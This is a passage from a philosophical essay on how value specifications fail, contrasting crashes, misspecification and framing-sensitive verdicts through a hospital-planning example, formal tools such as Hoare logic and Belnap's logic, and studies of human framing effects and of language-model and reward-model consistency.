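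The definition of a crash doesn't involve *s*. Someone who thinks the standard covers every plan and someone who thinks there is no standard can therefore agree that *f* crashed when it left the field for plan C blank. They may disagree about whether the blank is a fault, since that depends on whether plan C is in dom(*s*). Misspecification is defined in terms of *s*, but only where *s* has a value, so neither definition requires every plan to have a right answer.

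However, the domain depends on whether the task is to score single plans or to compare pairs of them. If the planner can rank plan C above plan A but cannot score C, then C is outside dom(*s*) when the inputs are single plans, but the pair (C, A) is inside dom(*s*) when the inputs are pairs.

A deflationist would examine *f* together with its rule for blanks, since the two combined form a function with no gaps. The notation can describe either function, but it doesn't determine which one should be called the specification.

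A partial function also cannot represent contradictions, because it has at most one output for each input. The written policy that gives plan C both 200 and 10 is not a partial function. If *f* instead returns a set of scores, plan A gets {50}, a blank field becomes the empty set, and the policy returns {10, 200} for plan C.

### Where an output exists and where it is reliable

So far, dom(*f*) is only the domain of definition, the cases in which *f* returns something. It can be much larger than the domain of validity, especially in a neural network, a learned model that passes a list of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Apart from numerical faults such as overflow, every step has a result, so the network returns a number for any input in the right format. If the hospital's network takes a plan as a list of 100 numbers, it will score any list of 100 numbers, including one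 from a random-number generator, and it would have done so even before it was trained. Its domain of definition depends on the input format and doesn't show where its scores are reliable.

If the domain of validity is defined as the set of plans where *f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*), the claim that wrong verdicts come from outside the domain is circular, as before. Programmers avoid this circularity by stating the domain in advance.

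Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation *P* {*Q*} *R*, which means that if *P*, the precondition, is true before program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when it finishes. For the hospital's formula, *P* could be "every patient has exactly one body" and *R* could be "the output is the number of patient-years by the planner's standard". Plan C makes *P* false, so a score of 200 doesn't refute the claim. A score of 60 for plan A, where every patient has one body, would refute it.

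Stated this way, the domain view can be tested against evidence. It is harder to apply to a learned model because nobody wrote down the model's precondition. The engineers know which plans the model learned from, but they may not know what those plans have in common with the other plans it would score correctly.

In Hoare's treatment of arithmetic, one limitation can produce either kind of failure. A computer stores whole numbers only up to some maximum, and a calculation overflows when its result would be larger. Hoare described three ways of handling overflow. Suppose the hospital's score field has two digits, so its maximum is 99, and the correct score for plan C is 200.

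| What happens on overflow | Score for plan C | Place among plans A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| The result does not exist, and the program never completes the operation | None | None |
| The result is the maximum | 99 | First |
| The count starts again from 0 after the maximum | 0 | Last |

Hoare gave nine basic axioms of arithmetic that hold for all three ways of handling overflow, so a proof that uses only those axioms can't determine whether the software will crash or print a wrong number. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a further axiom about what happens just past the maximum. Crashing and misspecification have the same cause here, but they differ in whether the planner gets a number she may act on. She does if the program prints 99 or 0, but not if it stops. This difference counts against a deflationist who might take the shared axioms as a sign that the two failures are the same.

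### Correct whenever it finishes

In Hoare's notation, *P* {*Q*} *R* describes the result only if the program finishes, so it doesn't cover programs that crash. His main example is a program that divides one whole number *x* by another, *y*, using repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder *r* to *x* and a quotient *q* to 0. Then, as long as *r* is at least *y*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. To divide 17 by 5, it takes *r* from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and stops with *q* = 3.

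He proved that if the program finishes, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, and *r* is less than *y*. The proof has no precondition, so it covers division by zero. When *y* = 0, the program subtracts 0 from *r* forever, so it never gives an answer, right or wrong. If the hospital used it to calculate plan C's patient-years per bed, and digital copies need no beds, the planner would wait indefinitely for a result, even though the program had been proved correct.

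Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call a program partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates. A totally correct program also has to terminate, and they extended Hoare's method to prove both properties at once. Hoare thought that, apart from ruling out infinite loops, it was probably better to prove only that the results are correct if the program finishes, and to rely on the computer to warn if it ran out of storage or time, because proving more would require knowing many details of the particular machine.

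The same division works for value functions, even if the standard has gaps. It separates two requirements:

- Partial correctness: wherever *f* has an output, *s* has the same output.
- Coverage: wherever *s* has an output, *f* has one too.

If we treat a function as the set of its input–output pairs, partial correctness means *f* ⊆ *s*. If we also narrow the silent cases in the earlier table to missing outputs, the table's cells differ in which requirement they break.

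| Case | Partial correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | Broken | Met |
| Invented verdict | Broken | Met |
| Omission | Met | Broken |
| Shared silence | Met | Met |

A specification that meets both requirements everywhere matches its standard exactly, and gives no verdict where the standard gives none. Separating the two requirements is probably the clearest way to formally state the view that the failures are distinct, since a crash can't violate partial correctness and a wrong verdict doesn't affect coverage. For example, a program that leaves every field blank is partially correct but useless. The table also includes invented verdicts, which the original definitions of crashing and misspecification did not cover.

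The deflationary view has a formal version too. Hehner (1999), in *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness*, treats termination as one more thing that people can observe about a computation, and gives it a variable *h*, which is true if the computation halts. With precondition *P* and required result *R*, the two kinds of correctness become

partial correctness: (*P* and *h*) implies *R*

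total correctness: *P* implies (*h* and *R*)

The second formula is false if a program halts with the wrong result or never halts. By that test, crashing is one way of not meeting a specification. But the formula needs a required result *R* for every case that satisfies *P*. If the planner's standard has no score for plan C, there is no result to use for *R* in that case. The hospital could require the program to stop and ask the planner, but then stopping would be the correct result.

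### Sets of value functions

A blank field can record that the planner has no score for plan C, but not that she thinks it is worth between 10 and 200 patient-years. She can express this with a set of value functions *U*, each of which gives every plan a score. Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if and only if

*u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*.

The three ideal selves described earlier form such a set. They agree that plan A is better than plan B, but they score plan C at 200, 100 and 10, so neither plan A nor plan C is at least as good as the other. Raising plan A's score to 51 doesn't change this, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

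John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, conceded in 1944 that people may not always be able to decide which of two options they prefer. They thought a theory that allowed for this would need a utility with several dimensions, which they considered less satisfactory and did not develop. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed the idea in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). In their version, a gamble *p* is at least as good as a gamble *q* if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every utility function in the set *U*.

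They proved that a possibly incomplete ranking of gambles has a representation of this kind exactly when it satisfies independence and continuity, provided the possible prizes form a compact space. Independence is the mixing axiom from the apples-and-oranges example. Continuity means that if every gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the gamble the first sequence approaches is at least as good as the gamble the second approaches. Roughly, a compact space includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. The planner can therefore give up completeness, keep the other standard axioms and still calculate.

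The set also limits the damage from a gap. In the earlier example, plan B had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strange outcome with no score, so the plan had no expected score. Suppose instead that the planner's value functions score the strange outcome anywhere from −100 to 100. Plan B's expected score is then between 39.86 and 40.06, and every function ranks plan A higher. This works only because the range is limited, since a function that scored the strange outcome above 10,040 would rank plan B first. The theorem rules out the Pasadena game in a similar way, since a continuous utility function on a compact space has a highest and a lowest value.

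Before this work, economists had tried to use a single function. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a utility function that respects every preference the person has. If she prefers *p* to *q*, then *p* has the higher expected utility, but *p* can also have the higher expected utility when she has no preference between them. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated and gave stronger conditions under which it holds. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a function exists under their own conditions by scaling and adding functions from the set.

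For the hospital, adding the three selves' scores gives plan A 150, plan B 120 and plan C 310. The sum keeps plan A above plan B, the only ranking on which the selves agree, but it also puts plan C above plan A, a pair they disagree about. If the planner gives the third self ten times as much weight as each of the others, plan A scores 600, plan B 480 and plan C 400. Plan A is still above plan B, but now it is also above plan C. Dubra and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the original preferences from a function like this. It never reverses a ranking the selves agree on, but it hides every case where they disagree.

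### What the set stands for

The set doesn't show why its functions disagree. It can fit any of the four explanations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists for pairs that people can't rank: ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity. If the planner is only ignorant of the right ranking, each function is a hypothesis about it, and she can give each one a probability and maximise expected value as usual.

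If the problem is vagueness, the natural interpretation is supervaluationism. On this theory, a sentence with a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose "patient" is vague, so that plan C could acceptably have any whole number of patients from 1 to 20, each gaining ten years. "Plan A is better than plan B" is true on all twenty readings, so it is true. "Plan C is better than plan A" is true on the readings with six or more patients and false on the rest, so it is neither true nor false.

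On each of the twenty readings, plan C is better than plan A, worse than it, or equal to it. So if the standard is vague, it is true that one of the three relations holds, although it isn't true of any particular one that it holds. Completeness is preserved in this sense. If the plans are incomparable, none of the three relations holds and completeness is false. The same twenty functions fit both accounts, so writing down the set doesn't tell us whether the standard is incomplete or vague.

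The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz refines the method by replacing numerical functions with rankings, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. According to the encyclopedia entry, he counts two options as on a par if some permissible rankings place one higher and some place the other higher, and as incomparable if no permissible ranking relates them. Plans A and C would be on a par if the planner could reasonably rank them either way. Plan A and a painting for the lobby might be incomparable, because no reasonable ranking of medical plans includes the painting.

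None of these sets can represent a contradiction. If we turn each of the two conflicting clauses in the hospital's policy into a value function, one function ranks plan C above plan A and the other ranks it below. The set then represents the policy as leaving the plans unranked, although the policy ranks them both ways.

### Belnap's four values

The American logician Nuel Belnap developed a four-valued logic that distinguishes these situations. He designed it for a computer that answers questions from a database, where entries may be missing or may conflict. A statement can be true, false, neither (the computer has no information about it) or both (the computer has information for and against it). Belnap's *How a Computer Should Think* proposes that people should sometimes use this logic.

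In *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons*, Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke applied an extension of the logic to the statement "*x* is at least as good as *y*". They consider the reasons for the statement separately from the reasons against it, because a lack of objections is not a reason in favour. In one of their examples, a faculty is choosing students for a management course, and one candidate has better grades than another in almost every subject but a very bad grade in management science. A common method ranks her at least as high only if most of the criteria favour her and none gives strong grounds for a veto. She fails because of the veto, but a candidate with neither a majority nor a veto fails too. Tsoukiàs and colleagues object that the method gives both candidates the same result, although their situations are very different.

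Comparing two plans requires evaluating the statement in both directions. The table gives five of the possible combinations for plans A and C.

| "C is at least as good as A" | "A is at least as good as C" | Situation in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | The formula counts every copy, so plan C is better |
| True | True | The plans are tied |
| False | False | The planner has compared them and judged that neither is as good as the other |
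| Neither | Neither | The register has no rule for copies |
| Both | Both | One clause of the policy favours plan C and the other favours plan A |

Ordinary two-valued logic allows only three kinds of relation between two plans, if we ignore which plan comes first: preference, a tie and incomparability. Tsoukiàs and Vincke prove in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory* that a suitable logic with *n* values allows *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or ten for four values. The extra relations include partial cases, such as when the policy clearly supports one direction and contradicts itself about the other.

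Belnap's logic also keeps a contradiction from spreading. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. The policy contradicts itself about plans A and C, so a program that reasoned classically could derive from it that plan B is better than plan A, even though that comparison has nothing to do with copies. This inference is invalid in Belnap's logic, so the hospital can still use the policy to compare ordinary plans.

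The labels depend on what one counts as a reason. Tsoukiàs and colleagues give a rule for options whose value lies somewhere in an interval. There is a reason for "*x* is at least as good as *y*" if the highest possible value of *x* is at least the lowest possible value of *y*. There is a reason against it if the highest possible value of *y* exceeds the lowest possible value of *x* by more than some threshold. Suppose plan C is worth between 10 and 200, plan A is worth exactly 50, and the threshold is 30. By this rule, the statement that plan A is at least as good as plan C is "both", because 50 is more than 10 and 200 is more than 80. This happens because the planner doesn't know how much plan C is worth, even though no clauses conflict. A "both" is evidence of a contradictory specification only if the reasons come from the specification.

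The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* adds that Belnap's interpretation works perfectly only for a single computer whose sources report statements as simply true or false. If the hospital's program gets its information from other programs that can output "both", it needs more values to keep track of their reports.

Belnap's four truth values describe the information that a specification contains, not what is really better. A deflationist can accept all four and still hold that, according to the standard, every statement about plan C is simply true or false. The logic therefore supports the claim that undefined, contradictory and definite verdicts differ from one another, but not the claim that anyone's values have gaps.

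### Descriptions and repeated runs

Each of these tools takes a plan as its input, but a program only ever receives a description of a plan. This makes it possible to define a framing-sensitive verdict. Let *f* take descriptions as inputs, and write *d* ~ *d*′ when two descriptions refer to the same case. Then *f* is framing-sensitive if there are descriptions *d* and *d*′ such that

*d* ~ *d*′ but *f*(*d*) ≠ *f*(*d*′).

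The model that returned 200 when plan C was described as "twenty people" and 10 when it was described as "one patient with twenty running backups" may have an output for every description. It can then be a total function of descriptions, but it is not a function of cases, because it gives the same case two different scores. At least one of those scores must be wrong if the standard assigns plan C a single score, and neither has any basis in the standard if it assigns none.

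The definition requires a right answer about which descriptions are equivalent, though not a right verdict. Equivalence is easy to judge when the descriptions differ only in whether plan A or plan B comes first on the form. It is harder with "people" and "backups", for the reason given earlier. A critic could say that the symbol ~ reintroduces the standard that the definition of a crash was supposed to exclude.

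To represent unstable verdicts, *f* must take another input for whatever varies between runs. One can then measure the variance of *f* over repeated runs on the same description. If a model scores plan C at 200 in half its runs and at 10 in the other half, the average is 105 and the variance is 95², or 9,025. Variance can mislead when the planner needs only a ranking. A model that alternates between 190 and 210 has a variance of 100 but always ranks plan C above plan A. A better measure then is the proportion of runs in which plan C ranks above plan A. The verdict is stable if this proportion is 0 or 1, and least stable if it is one half.

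The effects described by the two definitions can be mistaken for each other. Someone who tries each wording once and gets scores of 200 and 10 may have found a framing effect or only random variation. To tell which, they have to run each wording many times and compare the full distributions of scores.

### What choices can reveal

An outsider may not be able to see the domains, sets and reasons that these definitions refer to. Suppose he can observe only which plans the planner funds. If she picks plan C over plan A, he learns little from that choice, because a complete ranking with plan C on top would explain it. Observing many choices may not help either. The planner could have the gaps of all three ideal selves but settle every decision by adding up their scores. She would then make the same choices as someone whose complete ranking was given by the sum.

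Some patterns of choice are more informative. If she makes both swaps in the simple money pump, from A⁺ to plan C and then to plan A, she can't be following one complete and stable ranking that puts A⁺ above A. But she may have changed her mind between the swaps, or made a mistake.

Her choice from a larger set of plans can also be informative. Plan D treats three patients, who gain five years each, and makes ten copies of another patient that each run for ten years.

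| | Plan A | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 50 | 200 | 115 |
| Second self | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Third self | 50 | 10 | 25 |

No self ranks plan D first, but no other plan beats it on all three rows, since the third self puts it above plan C and the others put it above plan A. The encyclopedia entry on rational choice describes two rules that give different results for such options. Aumann suggested that a person may choose any option as long as no other is preferred to it, which allows plan D. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed only options that come first on at least one function in the set, which excludes plan D. A planner who funds plan D is not maximising any one self's score. An observer would have to know the three selves to notice this, because someone who just liked mixed plans could have a complete ranking that puts plan D first.

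How much an observer can learn from behaviour also depends on what counts as behaviour. Hehner points out that people choose which quantities a specification is about, and that they must be able to check an observation against it. If the only quantity is which plan gets the money, a blank and a low score for plan C can look identical. An observer who can also read the score field can tell them apart. He still can't observe that a program will never finish, because however long he waits, it might finish in the next minute, but he can observe that it produced no score by Friday. Hehner prefers to reason about running time instead of termination alone, which seems more useful for a hospital with a deadline.

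| Tool | What it can express | What it cannot express | View it favours | Whether behaviour alone could reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial functions | Missing verdicts, wrong verdicts, and gaps in the standard | Contradictions, and partial knowledge of a score | Crashing is a failure of its own kind | Only if the observer can see the blank as well as the final choice |
| Preconditions, and partial and total correctness | Where a specification is supposed to work, and whether it fails by answering wrongly or by not answering | What the right result is where the standard has none | The domain view for preconditions, and the deflationary view if one formula requires both an answer and its correctness | A wrong result, yes, if the right one is known; a missing one only by a deadline |
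| Sets of value functions | Which comparisons are settled and which are open | Contradictions, and whether an open comparison is due to ignorance, vagueness or a real gap | The domain view, although a deflationist can treat the functions as hypotheses | Not from one choice; repeated choices can count against a complete and stable ranking |
| Belnap's four values | Undefined and contradictory verdicts as separate conditions | How much better one plan is, and whether the standard itself has gaps | Crashing is a failure of its own kind | No, because the observer has to see the reasons for and against |
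| Functions of descriptions and runs | Framing-sensitive and unstable verdicts | Which of the conflicting outputs is right, and which descriptions are equivalent | The deflationary view where the standard gives a verdict, and otherwise none | Yes, by rewording and repeating the question, if the observer knows which wordings are equivalent |

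## Whether an unstable or framing-sensitive verdict counts as a verdict

Running the hospital's model many times shows how much its scores for plan C vary, but not whether those scores reflect a verdict. The same doubt can arise about the planner. Suppose her score for plan C, like the model's, drops from 200 to 10 when a colleague describes the copies as backups instead of people.

She may have a real verdict about plan C, but the wording shifts her answers away from it. At least one of the two scores is then wrong by her own standard, and software that copied it would be misspecified. Or she may have had no verdict until her colleague asked, and made one from whatever his question brought to mind. The failure is then a crash, and neither score is wrong, because there was no earlier score for it to differ from.

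The hospital needs to know whether the planner has a verdict before it tries to fix anything. If she does, the hospital can ask her in several ways and correct for the effect of each wording. If she doesn't, the same procedure produces a number that depends on which questions the hospital happened to ask.

### The disease problem

The best-known evidence about wording comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that a disease was going to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three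 chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

| Description | Chose the sure programme | Chose the risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Each student saw only one description, so the experiment couldn't show whether any individual would change their answer. But if the groups were alike, at most 22% of people would choose the sure programme under both descriptions and at most 28% would choose the risky one under both, so at least half would change their choice with the wording.

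Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less the further it is from that point. Suppose the felt value of saving or losing a number of lives is its square root, made negative for losses. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the risky programme looks better. If this is right, the answers follow a rule, but the rule doesn't show which of the two choices a person would stand by.

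Later studies have mostly found the same effect, though a smaller one. Gaines (2025) reports in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that 36 teams repeated the experiment and found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original, with 99% confidence. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on the website Mechanical Turk chose the sure programme when the question mentioned lives saved, and 41.0% when it mentioned deaths. About a quarter of them had seen the problem before, but this made no difference to the size of the effect.

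Gaines put a version of the question to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, when a deadly disease was no longer hypothetical. The wording shifted their choices by only about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. This is only weak evidence that people who have thought seriously about a choice have a verdict that wording can't change. Most other replications from that year found a clear effect, and in his own survey the shift was about 20 points among people who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19, although that group was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

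The effect is an inconsistency only if both descriptions refer to the same programmes. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure programme would then be better under the first description than under the second, and people could choose differently without contradicting themselves. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, tested this by making the wording precise and found that the framing effect survived.

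Other descriptions differ in what they emphasise. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) discusses the philosopher Bermúdez's example of Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. Bermúdez thinks someone can rationally value the act differently under the two descriptions, even while knowing that they describe the same act. Kühberger finds this harder to accept when the same project is described as having a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. "People" and "backups" seem closer to Agamemnon's case, because each word supplies a reason that the other leaves out. The planner could endorse both reasons and still have no verdict about how they balance.

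### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Students filling in a short questionnaire may never have thought about the problem before, but professional philosophers have thought a great deal about problems of this kind. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether this protects philosophers from bias. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

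Participants rated ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar that would kill one person, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone rated diverting the boxcar with a switch. Half also rated pushing a man into its path, and the other half rated dropping him there by pulling a lever. The order of the two cases was random. The table shows average ratings for the two groups combined. The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

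| Case | Rating when it came first | Rating when it came second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Lever | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The average rating of the switch crossed the neutral point of 4, moving from good to bad. But whatever the order, pushing had the worst average and the switch had the best, though sometimes by as little as 0.1 over the lever. The answers are therefore somewhat useful for ranking the three cases, but not for determining whether flipping the switch is good or bad.

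Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order and wording of the questions than non-philosophers. In versions of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the first question they saw mentioned deaths and 32% did when it mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers. Half the participants were told to reflect, including on other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took up to twice as long as the rest, but order and wording affected them about as much.

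Effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on these issues. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who would settle the matter by asking people whether they have a verdict, since those who said yes were swayed about as easily as those who said no.

An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of cases also affected which general principles philosophers accepted. One was the doctrine of the double effect, which says that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. After seeing the cases in one order, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% after the other order. The larger study did not reproduce this difference, finding 59% and 62%.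 Philosophers' principles may therefore be more stable than their reactions to cases.

These results give some support to Carlsmith's worry that a person's considered judgement could depend on what she happened to think about first. Participants gave pushing and the switch the same rating 24% of the time when they saw the switch first, and 45% of the time when they saw it second. Many of those who began with pushing apparently carried their disapproval over to the switch, so their ratings were consistent but depended partly on the order of the questions. However, a minute or two at a screen is far from ideal reflection, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people.

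### Preferences people construct when asked

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had. Some of the evidence comes from a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, which Tversky and Kahneman cite for the finding that people who price bets rank them differently from people who choose between them. For example, someone might choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one.

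If she had a settled preference, pricing and choosing should both have revealed it. Tversky and Kahneman say that pricing suffers from "a severe anchoring bias", which fits the idea of a real preference that one method measures badly. On the construction view, pricing and choosing are two ways of forming a preference, and neither has to be a faulty measurement. The same could be true of the planner if she scores plan C low but funds it whenever she must choose between it and plan A.

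One reply is that reflection removes some of these effects, which it could hardly do if there were no verdict to recover. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. They first chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, then between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Adding up each pair gives the following bets.

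| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The second pair is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the pairs already added up, all 86 people in another group chose the second. The first group also wanted more money, but the original presentation obscured which pair offered it. Their popular choice was a mistake, so a value function that reproduced it would be misspecified.

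The disease problem is harder to resolve. Tversky and Kahneman observe that even after someone has compared the two descriptions, it isn't obvious which preference she should give up. They compare her to a traveller who notices that the relative heights of two mountains seem to change as she moves. The traveller can conclude that some of her impressions are wrong without knowing the true heights. But they add that decisions have no objective standard like the height of a mountain, and the first reading needs a substitute for that standard.

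They also think that people would want their preferences not to depend on wording. If the planner wants this, she has a reason to reject the combination of 200 and 10, even if neither score is wrong by itself. A deflationist could call the combination a misspecification because it conflicts with the planner's view about how scores should behave. But she can't use that view to choose a replacement, since any single score would satisfy it.

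Tversky and Kahneman suggest that asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" can help with difficult decisions. This gives a person something outside her present choices to check them against. It is good advice for choosing a holiday, but it won't help much with plan C, where the dispute is over how many people will exist to have feelings.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

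When there is a right answer, statisticians can divide a system's errors into two parts. Bias is the difference between its average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. If error means the squared distance from the right answer, then

average error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the standard counts each copy as half a patient and so scores plan C at 100. A steady model scores it at 140 every time, while an erratic model scores it at 60 in half its runs and 140 in the other half.

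| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 140 | 100 |
| Bias² | 1,600 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 1,600 |
| Average error of a single run | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Average error of the mean of 25 runs | 1,600 | 64 |

Each model misses by 40 on a single run. Averaging independent runs divides the variance by the number of runs but does not change the bias, so the mean of 25 runs of the erratic model is typically off by about 8. Suppose the planner compares plan C with an ordinary plan worth 120. The steady model always wrongly ranks plan C first. The erratic model makes the same mistake in half of its single runs, but averaging 25 runs reduces the error rate to less than 1%.

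The bias and the errors in this table depend on the standard's figure of 100 for plan C. If the standard has no figure for that plan, the erratic model's scores still have an average of 100 and a variance of 1,600, but their bias is undefined. Averaging still makes the scores steadier, and the planner could easily mistake that steadiness for accuracy.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division to ask whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They measured the share of error that comes from variance and called it error-incoherence. It is 0 for the steady model in the table and 1 for the erratic one. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

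They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since replaced. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions take longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy.

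Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias didn't change, as the formula predicts. Few agents acting in the world could use this remedy, because they usually can't undo an action and try again.

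The experiments needed questions with right answers because bias is defined relative to a target. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the replies differed. That variation also increased with the length of the reasoning.

A test question can have a right answer even if the model has no verdict of its own. Sonnet 4, for instance, responded differently in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. The test can count responses that differ from its answer key as errors, but those responses might not depart from any view the model holds about disconnection. Similarly, it would be an omission if the hospital planner were sure that plan C is worth 10 but her software's scores didn't reflect any stable value.

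### Moral advice that depends on yes and no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing over acting.

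In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias people did not show. These models' advice could therefore change with the phrasing of the question even when the physical action was the same. At the hospital, such a model might answer "no" both when the planner asks whether she should fund the copies and when she asks whether she should refuse to fund them.

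Treating the preference for "no" as a bias and subtracting it assumes that the model has some underlying preference that doesn't depend on the phrasing. Suppose the model says yes to funding the copies in 30% of runs, and no to refusing them in 60%. It then favours the copies 30% of the time under one phrasing and 60% under the other. If the phrasing shifts both results equally and in opposite directions, the shift is 15 percentage points, and without it the model would favour the copies 45% of the time, which is hardly a verdict against them.

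### Coherent values and unstable surveys

Two studies from early 2025 seem to disagree about whether language models have values. *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single consistent utility function. It reported that the fit improved as models became more capable, and concluded that value systems had emerged in them.

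*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined studies that give language models social science surveys to find out which culture's values they share. It tested three assumptions behind such studies: that the result is a property of the model and not of the test's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. It found significant limitations in these surveys and called for systematic robustness checks.

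Both findings could be true, partly because one concerns preferences over outcomes and the other concerns cultural attitudes. A model's preferences can also be coherent under each description of the options but differ between descriptions. For example, the hospital's model ranks the plans C, A, B when the description is about people, and A, B, C when it is about backups.

Neither ranking contains a cycle, and a utility function fits each perfectly. A researcher who used only one description would find a coherent set of values and could not tell that the other description produces a different set. Coherence is therefore good evidence that a model has verdicts under the conditions of the test, but much weaker evidence that those verdicts would stay the same under a new questionnaire, which is the assumption Khan and colleagues questioned.

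### Reward models and rewording

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers. A reward model is close to a value specification in the sense used here, and an unstable one can pass its instability on to the model it trains. *reWordBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, made small changes to the inputs of a standard test and found that all the top-scoring reward models were brittle. The changes preserved the meaning of the inputs, or at least which of two answers was better, and some targeted prompts about code, mathematics or safety. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, reports large drops in accuracy even after minor edits.

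Describing a drop in accuracy assumes that one answer really is better, which is usually reasonable for mathematics or code. Wu and colleagues tried to make the scores more consistent through regularisation, which adds a constraint to training. Language models trained with the steadier scores also produced better outputs, according to automatic judges, as one would expect if the inconsistent scores had been obscuring a real verdict. However, some of the edits were paraphrases written by other models, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so a few of the score changes may reflect real changes in meaning.

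The same training could make the hospital's model give plan C one score under both descriptions. That score might be 10 or 200, depending on the model's other training data. If the planner's standard has no figure for plan C, the training would replace a framing-sensitive verdict with an invented one that looks better in a consistency test.

### What convergence would show

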